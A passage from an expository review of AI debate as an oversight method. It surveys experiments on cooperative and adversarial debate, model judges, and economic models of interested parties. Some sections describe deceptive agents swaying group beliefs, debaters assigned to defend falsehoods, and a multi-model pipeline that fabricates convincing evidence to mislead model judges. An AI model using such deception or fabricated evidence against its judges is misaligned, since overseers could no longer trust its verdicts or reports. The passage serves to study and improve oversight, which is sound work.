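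The reasons the debaters give are better evidence for cooperation. For debates between Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on the maths task, Chen and colleagues checked whether the transcript identified the same kind of error as the human annotators. A method would gain nothing on this test by answering "error" more often. Cooperative debate identified 29% of the cases where required content was missing and half of the calculation errors, while competitive debate identified none. DeepSeek-R1 alone also found half of the calculation errors, but only 14% of the cases of missing content.

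### Broader comparisons

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Chen and colleagues report that cooperative debate beats earlier debate protocols by up to ten percentage points. In the revised paper, they add that repeated runs confirm the advantage is statistically significant. They also compare cooperative debate with debates that aim at consensus, like those of Du and colleagues, and find that the consensus debates end up near the average of the two models' separate scores. When one model is much stronger, it tends to give up its correct judgment. A perfect referee who picked the right answer whenever either model had it would remove between 18% and 77% of the errors, so combining models could help a lot if their correct answers survive the discussion.

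*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, with nine models and 13 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and visual puzzles. It concludes that collaborative debate consistently beats adversarial debate. On text questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.0% accuracy with a single answer, 53.9% in a collaborative group discussion and 38.2% in an adversarial debate. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 66.2%, 68.7% and 60.1%.

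The "collaborative" methods here are discussions in which the models work toward a consensus, the kind that Chen and colleagues also consider a failure. Only one method is adversarial. In it, one model is told to play devil's advocate and dispute what another says, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Collaboration did not always help either. A second collaborative method, which pushes the models to reason in different ways, scored below a single answer with all five models on text questions, though it did well on questions with images. Asking GPT-4o-mini several times and taking the most common answer achieved much of the benefit of discussion, scoring 68.2%.

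Li and colleagues find that adversarial debate does less damage as models improve. It scored 1.7 points below a single answer with Qwen2.5-14B and 12.8 points below with Llama-3.1-8B. The trend is loose, since GPT-4o-mini did best of the five models on text questions and still lost 6.1 points. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the gap may be quite different today.

Cooperation also has theoretical support that doesn't depend on prompts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't yet know the right answers or how the judge decides, only a set of rules the judge might be using. Questions arrive one at a time, and after each debate the debaters learn the verdict but never the correct answer. In some of these problems, opposed debaters can't learn to propose correct answers, while a cooperating pair learns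 after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating pair can choose arguments for what the verdict will reveal about the judge, whereas an opponent who wants to win chooses arguments that defeat the proposal.

Lechner and colleagues treat the cooperating pair as a single learner who wants to find the truth, so they assume honesty, which a real protocol would have to ensure. Learning through a judge is also sensitive to the judge's errors. For some problems, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge never errs, but *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning, where the learner is shown the correct answers with some errors mixed in, mistakes needn't multiply in this way.

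### Going wrong without any lies

Truthful participants can still talk each other out of correct answers. Wynn and colleagues formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in various combinations, and had each group discuss questions for two rounds and then take a majority vote. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a group of two Llamas and one Mistral scored 51.8% by voting on its first answers and 43.6% after discussion. A group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Other groups improved, including the one with one of each model, which rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

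When models changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer if no other model in the group shared it, and some that kept their correct answer in the first round abandoned it in the second. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. The payoff existed only in the prompt, as did the shared aim in Chen and colleagues' cooperative debates, so telling a model to pursue the truth may not make it any better at doing so.

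Later studies found the same weakness. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that disagreements often ended because models echoed one another without giving reasons, though groups of three resisted this better than pairs. *SLMJury* (2026) used a panel of small models as judges. In one set-up, a model with the correct verdict gave it up in 35–40% of the cases where the panel began by disagreeing. The prompt asked models to criticise their own verdicts, which led the correct model to question its verdict when it faced two opposing arguments. Chen and colleagues' protocol also includes self-criticism, which is intended to make debaters more honest.

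Discussion can do harm that final accuracy doesn't show. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the answers of groups of three models before and after discussion. With two kinds of model, discussion was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote, and with a third kind there was no clear gain. But after discussion, all three members more often gave the same wrong answer, which would mislead anyone who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the important facts about an issue among several models and tracked which facts survived the discussion. Up to 72% disappeared while the models' positions converged.

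### One deceptive member in a cooperative group

Cooperative debate is also vulnerable to a participant who doesn't cooperate. Wynn and colleagues recount that in 2024 Amayuelas and colleagues introduced an adversary into a collaborative debate to see whether the collaboration would hold up.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, measured how attackers affect what other models believe in discussions among ten models. One or three attackers kept asserting a plausible false answer to a factual question, and after every round the researchers privately asked each of the other models what it believed. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary models ended up with the false answer. This rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three.

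With three attackers present, ordinary members privately held the false answer in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. Members who still had the right answer often failed to defend it, and those who had switched passed the false answer on to others. Prior knowledge of the subject didn't predict which models would resist. In the groups Huang and colleagues describe, many members are honest but hardly anyone takes on the job of refuting the liar, whereas a competitive debate gives that job to the opponent.

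Not every study finds models so easily led: in *MADBench* (2026), honest members seldom abandoned correct answers even when attackers outnumbered them.

A liar does more harm if it holds evidence the others need. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each group member had part of the evidence, and the group had to combine the parts to work out what happened. A majority settled on the truth in 261 of 360 groups when everyone was honest, but in only 51 when the member in a key role was deceptive. About half of the failed groups settled on the deceiver's false account, and the other half reached no agreement. Another important witness still gave the same truthful testimony, but that was seldom enough to bring a majority to the truth.

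A member can mislead the group without lying. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the misinformed models had read false passages and argued from them in good faith. On one set of questions, one misinformed member in a group of three lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and three lowered it by 17 to 23 points. Instructing these debaters to be truthful can't fix this, because they are already honest and their evidence is false. Checking their quotations against the passages wouldn't help either, because the models report the passages accurately.

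## Can a judge find the truth when one debater must defend a falsehood?

In most experiments on judged debate, one debater has to defend a wrong answer. If Chen and colleagues' proposition described such debates well, judges would do no better with a debate than without one. The experiments can test that prediction, but not Irving and colleagues' hope that competition leads debaters to choose the truth, because these debaters don't choose which answer to defend.

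### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first results were negative. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate in front of human judges, using questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They reported the results in two papers, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

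A year later, Michael and colleagues took questions from the same set and found a clear gain. Their judges couldn't read the story. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was verbatim. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with no limit on the number of rounds.

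Judges started close to 50-50 and ended with the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers also scored judges on their stated probabilities, with a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure they did worse questioning a consultant than they would have by saying "50%" at the start.

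Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from one of these consultants. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates the debater with the correct answer neglected something important in the story. In a quarter of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening speech.

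When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with 78% accuracy in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges found the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong one, and in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. An opponent has little to correct if the adviser can't deceive anyone. (The comparison between debate and consultancy was also not fully controlled. The researchers added consultancies four months after the first debates, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime.)

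Khan and colleagues improved models' performance by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
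| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human judges and the model judge, even though one debater always argued for a falsehood. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate.

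These results may overstate how well debate works, because the models had been through training that favours honesty and tended to resist defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded, and had to choose more plausible wrong answers and rewrite the prompts to reduce this. Both they and Kenton and colleagues warn that a model without this tendency might be a more dangerous debater.

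### How much the checked quotations contribute

In another test, Khan and colleagues had the debaters argue without quotations. The judge's accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could now lie more easily. The researchers then showed the judge only the quotations, without the arguments, and the judge did considerably better than with both.

So the gain in these experiments came mainly from genuine evidence, and the arguing made the judge less accurate than it could have been. This fits the distinction between cheap talk and verifiable evidence. Khan and colleagues say that without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Kenton and colleagues add that such a tool may be unrealistic for the problems debate is meant to solve.

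Marking verified quotations also helps only if the judge takes the marks into account, and Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

Without such marking, fabricated evidence can be very effective. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write false claims based on real news articles and then invent support for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

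The invented evidence raised the models' ratings by 93% on average, which measures the size of the increase, not how often the models were convinced. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it, or from disbelief to near belief. Cruder fabrications, made with an earlier method, slightly lowered GPT-5's rating of the same claims, to 1.72. A judge that resists crude fabrications may therefore still be misled by more careful ones.

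Nobody argued against the evidence in this experiment, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate. But Wan and colleagues found that the models became more cautious when another model analysed what the evidence seemed designed to make them believe, and warned them. A debate opponent could give such a warning even when it can't prove that a document is fake, though judges might not heed a warning from someone with an interest in the verdict.

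### When the judge can see everything

Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters a clear but artificial advantage. Future AI systems may know more than their supervisors because they reason better, in which case debaters would have no passage to quote. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of task: questions about an article hidden from the judge, questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and questions about images that everyone could see. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges.

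Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks. When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four did better with debate than alone. All four did better when they could read the article than they did with debate.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results depended on which model was judging. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with a debate. The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. For those two judges, debate had a small benefit or none.

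They also read 24 debates that their best judge had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one may well hold for these puzzles, but the judge must still be able to recognise a correct refutation. The other 12 debates were about questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted the question to suit itself.

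### Letting the adviser choose its answer

In *Open Consultancy* (2024), a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, Fabien Roger objected to forcing the adviser to argue for wrong answers and proposed letting it choose which answer to defend.

Kenton and colleagues took this up by selecting existing consultancies in which the consultant had happened to be assigned the answer it would have given anyway. They selected "open" debates in the same way, with one debater defending its own answer and the other forced to oppose it. The model's own answer was correct for 88% of the questions about hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

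A judge who always believed such an adviser would be right 88% of the time on questions about the hidden articles, and on those questions open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate's advantage over forced consultancy therefore did not extend to open consultancy.

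However, the judges believed the open consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were slightly less likely to accept a correct answer and much more likely to reject an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues care more about the second effect. If verdicts serve as training rewards, a judge who approves whatever answer the model chooses will reinforce the model's mistakes.

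Even in an open debate of this kind, the second debater must defend a falsehood when the first is right, which may explain why judges lost some accuracy in those cases.

### Checking a critic or trusting it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares two formats, neither of which forces a model to argue for an assigned answer. In the debate format, a proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. A weaker judge that sees both the problem and the solution then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison format, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

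The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. They also read a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and recorded how often it had worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
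| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The two judges in the bottom rows tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Their critics were also no better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other three pairings, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge kept checking. Because these two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, and the gain for the largest Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

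Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting incorrect answers. They did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct answers about as often as before. On the programming problems, replacing one adviser with two independent ones did not produce the same gain, because the judge still had nobody looking for faults.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues got their best results from model judges after one or two rounds. In theory, debate helps the judge mainly through the exchange of points and counterpoints, so these experiments support giving the judge a second opinion more than they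 support debate.

The critic in this study had no reason to deceive the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's score, but a judge who simply adopted the critic's opinion would probably do the same. The transcripts suggest that the judges checked what the critic said, but a stricter test would use a critic who is trying to mislead them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* comes closer to that situation, with one model questioning another about its answer. In two tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioning model rejected most of these defences. They also propose that a reviewer should be convinced only by passed checks, not by explanations, and that each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim.

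Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a timetable has any conflicts. If the timetable violates one of its 40 requirements, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the problem. A single adviser who claims there are no conflicts can leave the organiser to search for one. An opponent who knows about the conflict can point to it, and the organiser then needs only one check. It doesn't matter whether the opponent is honest in general, because the organiser can check the claim against the timetable.

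### Judges who start with an opinion

Judges have no strong views about the plot of an obscure science fiction story, but they often do about real questions. A dishonest debater might then win by telling them what they already believe. Rahman and colleagues examined this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They divided their human and model judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that debate also improved the accuracy of the human judges in that study, but by less than in their own. The most accurate judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were models that had been assigned a persona.

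Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people are less likely to have firm views, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and no checked quotations. In one debate, the first copy argued the true statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second argued the false one, that it only funded research and then gave up. The first mentioned the Concorde. The second denied that a working supersonic airliner existed and concluded, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges had to decide without looking anything up.

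The researchers collected 507 decisions from people across all their experiments, and the main comparison uses 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. After a debate, 19 people had switched to the correct answer and four had abandoned it. After a consultancy, the numbers were 16 and 18. The consultant still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

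The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and the group had started unusually low. Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change is statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the correct answer and 25 switching away from it. The benefit looks real, but it is probably closer to ten points than to the sixteen gained by the first group.

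This gain is also far smaller than the 28 points that people gained in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they could rely on genuine quotations. People still gained something without such evidence, which suggests that the true side had the easier case to make, perhaps because it could mention things, like the Concorde, that some readers recognised. Sornwanee's model predicts a correct outcome when the true side has the easier case. Debate helped most among people who began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which still left most of them wrong.

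The model judges answered the same questions, and most of them knew the answers already.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

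Gemma, a small model, would have been right nearly three times out of four if it had ignored the debate, but after reading it, the model was about as accurate as if it had guessed. Real judges, unlike the ideal one in Chen and colleagues' proof, don't reliably fall back on what they knew beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but the drop is not quite statistically significant, and it was about as large when the model questioned a consultant instead.

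Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. They tested the second case by instructing the judge models to hold a false belief about the topic. After reading the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 got worse, from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some may have ignored the better argument because they were following the first instruction.

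## When can competition make dishonest debaters reveal the truth?

Irving and colleagues expect competition to make debaters honest, because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Even if they are right, training still has to reach the honest equilibrium and stay there. For example, they note that debaters who have learned to be honest could stop encountering lies, forget how to answer them, and then lose to the first debater who starts lying again.

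### Why lying might be harder

The game about a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog shows why a liar might struggle. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green another way, so he says that the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. She only has to describe what she sees, while Bob has to invent details that fit everything around them. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge, provided the players knew how to play.

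Each player may reveal only one pixel, but the option to do so lets the judge trust statements about many others. Alice can tell the judge the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If she gets it wrong, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take her description as true.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical result about which questions a judge can answer with the help of two debaters. It sorts questions in the standard way, by the computing resources they need. A polynomial-time algorithm takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual test of whether a computation is practical. The class P contains the questions such an algorithm can answer alone. NP contains the questions where such an algorithm can check a "yes" once someone supplies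 the right evidence, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

In the result, a polynomial-time algorithm *H* takes the place of the human judge. Alone, it can answer questions in P, and with one adviser who supplies evidence, it can answer questions in NP. When a second debater can reply, Alice wins only if she can say something to which Bob has no good answer. Each further round adds another layer of the same kind, so that Alice wins a debate about question *q* if

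∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the reply, it has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any question in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer as long as both debaters play their best moves.

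Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a hundred. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and she says 16 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100. The first figure is one too high, so Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it in turn. Each time, at least one of her new figures must be too high, and after seven halvings she is left claiming that 49 is prime. The judge finds that 49 = 7 × 7, and Bob wins. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, a hundred halvings would be enough.

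If Alice had said 25, Bob would have had no false half to point to. Telling the truth is therefore her best strategy, whether or not she is honest. Bob exposes her error only because doing so wins him the game.

The result assumes that the debaters always find the best move and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE, but the analogy gives them hope that the limit will be the models and their training, not the judge. Bob also had to know which half was wrong, and some false arguments are too long for an opponent to find the fault. The dispute also had to shrink to something the judge could test. If the judge couldn't tell whether 49 is prime, Alice could have insisted that it is, and the seven halvings wouldn't have helped the judge.

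### The digit experiment

The only machine experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. The "honest" debater was the one assigned to name the true digit, and the liar named another. They then took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all. Both debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move, using the judge's own network to see how it would respond.

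| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar must name its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column come from a demanding test, in which the researchers counted an image as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. Requiring the liar to commit to one digit mattered a great deal. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could adapt its story to the pixels already shown. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest debater won only 51.0% of the time without the rule.

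Neither debater could fake a pixel, so all the evidence was genuine. A liar that could invent pixels could have drawn the strokes of its chosen digit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that opposed debaters can correct each other's selective use of true evidence, but it didn't test whether they can expose fabricated evidence.

The liar's successes came mostly from passing digits off as an 8 or a 9, for example by making a 5 look like an 8. Irving and colleagues blame their rule that debaters could reveal only pixels containing some of the digit. An honest debater could see an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and showing it to the judge would have disproved the 8, but the rule did not allow it.

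### Interested parties with real evidence

Economists had studied a similar question three decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party can withhold information, but anything it does provide can be verified.

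They find that a sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. Imagine a car with an inspection score from 1 to 10, which the seller can show or hide but not alter. A sceptical buyer assumes that a missing score is a 1. Any seller with a higher score then gains by showing it, so the buyer learns the truth from a single self-interested seller. This works only if the buyer knows that the score exists and which way the seller would like to mislead. A naive buyer who treats a missing score as average will overpay for bad cars, because sellers with low scores hide them.

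Now suppose a rival dealer has the same inspection report and gains if the buyer thinks less of the car. If the naive buyer's guess is too high, the rival shows the report, and if it is too low, the seller does. The buyer ends up with the right score without being suspicious of anyone. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can in this way reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of this condition is that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known.

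The argument fails if the dealers can forge reports, because the buyer then sees both a flattering report and a damning one for every car, and the reports are no more informative than unverifiable claims. It also fails if the rival has never seen the report. Something like this happened in Michael and colleagues' human debates, where the debater with the correct answer often overlooked an important part of the story.

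Competition fails in a third way when neither party wants the fact known. If the rival sells the same model, and the report lists a fault that all these cars share, both dealers will keep quiet about it. A debate between two assigned answers has this weakness if both are wrong. A debater assigned Alaska and another assigned Bali have no reason to mention that Hawaii would be better than either. In the 2018 game, a debater could open with Hawaii and win.

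### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

The debaters may need to prove little. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) gives an example that can be framed as a lawsuit over damages of between $1 and $1,000. Both parties know the true amount, but the court doesn't. The claimant wants the highest possible award and has no evidence. The defendant wants the lowest possible award and can prove that any single wrong amount is wrong, but can't prove which amount is right.

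Suppose the court has time for two messages. If it takes both from the defendant, the only party with evidence, each message rules out a single amount, and in any equilibrium there are at least 998 amounts that the court can't tell apart.

The court does far better if it announces a rule and hears one message from each party. The claimant names an amount, and the court awards it unless the defendant disproves it, in which case the court awards $1. Suppose the true damage is $400. A claimant who asks for $700 gets $1, because the defendant can prove that the damage was not $700. A claimant who asks for $400 gets $400, because nobody can disprove a true claim. The claimant therefore names the right amount. These two messages help the court more than 500 pieces of evidence from the defendant alone, even though one of them is an unsupported statement from someone who would gladly lie.

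Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, prove a general version of the result that competition can make dishonest debaters reveal the truth. The judge accepts a claim if it comes with enough evidence, and keeps it until a debater refutes it and supports another. In a dispute about a firm's profits, for example, a debater who says they were $3 million must show $3 million in profits. Nobody can prove that no other profits are hidden, but a debater who knows of some can show them.

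Their proof starts by supposing that the debate ends in a false conclusion. For any two conclusions, at least one debater prefers the first and at least one prefers the second, so at least one debater would rather the judge believed the truth. That debater gets a turn to speak, and can refute the false claim and replace it with the true one, which nobody can refute. So the debate can't have been in equilibrium. The judge doesn't need to know who wants what, only that the debaters' preferences conflict. The version Lipman presents also assumes that every debater has the same evidence, which is realistic for two copies of one model reading the same text.

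Under these assumptions, every equilibrium leads to the truth. Chen and colleagues find that the worst equilibrium in their model leaves the judge no better off than before the debate. The results differ because their debaters can send the same messages whichever answer is correct, whereas a debater in Lipman and Seppi's model can't refute a true claim. Lipman notes that if people can forge property deeds, showing one proves only that the holder has owned a home or that someone has committed forgery. In the lawsuit, a defendant who could forge refutations would use them against every claim, and the award would always be $1.

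If a debate is too short, the judge can't always reach the truth even with genuine evidence. Lipman describes a model by Glazer and Rubinstein in which five facts each favour one of two debaters, and the judge wants to know which debater has the majority. If each debater can cite only one fact, the judge's best possible rule gives the wrong verdict in three of the 32 possible cases. Letting the first debater also claim which facts favour him removes the errors, because his opponent needs to disprove only one of those claims.

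In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears from two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. He finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can decide which side has to prove its case and draw a conclusion if that side fails to.

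### When checks miss some of the lies

Real checks are rarely perfect. In the example with Alice, Bob and the quotations, the judge is right 70% of the time without a debate and 83.4% with honest debaters. Now suppose both sides invent a quotation whenever they lack a genuine one, and a check removes 80% of the invented quotations before the judge sees them.

The debater on the true side has a genuine quotation 60% of the time and otherwise invents one. A fifth of the invented quotations survive, so it has a quotation to show the judge in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68% of debates. The debater on the false side has a genuine quotation only 10% of the time, so it has one to show in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%. As before, the judge changes its mind only when Bob shows a quotation and Alice doesn't. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.72 × 0.68 = 0.147 with Bob right and 0.7 × 0.32 × 0.28 = 0.063 with Bob wrong,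 so the debate raises the judge's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

| Share of inventions struck out | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 70.0% |
| 50% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 80.8% |
| all | 83.4% |

A check that catches half of the fake quotations provides less than a quarter of the possible benefit. A weak check seldom removes Alice's fake quotations, so the judge seldom has reason to change its mind. When it does, Bob's remaining quotation may well be fake too.

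In this example, the judge doesn't need to know how often the debaters lie. A judge who trusts whatever passes the check gives the same verdicts as an ideal judge in every row of the table. When only the false side lies, the 80% check also raises a trusting judge's accuracy from 42% to 75.1%, which is better than the judge would do by ignoring the debate.

A check can also reject genuine evidence. If the 80% check wrongly strikes out one genuine quotation in ten, accuracy falls from 78.4% to 76.4%. *Dueling experts and imperfect verification* (Yee, 2008) studies a judge who makes both kinds of mistake. The experts use good evidence when they have some in their favour and bad evidence when they don't, so they always contradict each other. But one of them always gives the judge whatever good evidence is available. The verdict's accuracy depends on how persuasive the experts are with good evidence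 and how well the judge can recognise it.

### Experiments with people who were paid to mislead

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested several of these conditions on 324 students. Participants answered maths problems with two possible answers, earning 50 cents for each correct answer and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. For each problem, two of them acted as experts and saw the solution. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't, and the other was paid the opposite way. The rest knew how the experts were paid, but not which expert was paid which way. Each expert could report either answer.

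When nothing restrained the experts, competition between them did not help participants on average. Participants did better when both experts happened to give the true answer, so agreement was a useful sign of the truth.

Fines for lying made both experts more truthful. A $15 fine raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44 percent. The effect of a $1 fine was not significantly different, even though the expert who wanted wrong answers could typically earn up to $5.50 on a problem. In one version, the experimenters checked every statement and replaced false ones with the correct answer. This improved participants' answers, but the experts did not become significantly more truthful unless they were also fined when caught. The debaters in the quotation example are in a similar position, because they are no worse off when an invented quotation is struck out than if they had no quotation.

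In the most telling version of the experiment, the experts could give reasons and answer each other's. The expert who wanted participants to fail lied every time, yet participants still answered better than those who worked alone. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that participants would improve only if a reason was clear enough for them to verify the answer themselves, as reasons about maths problems often are.

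A second speaker does not always help. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari ran an experiment in which senders with conflicting interests could misreport what they knew but faced a penalty for doing so. Decisions were no better with two senders than with one. Penalizing lies may discourage some of them, but it doesn't give a truthful sender a way to prove its case.

### Would a different scoring rule help?

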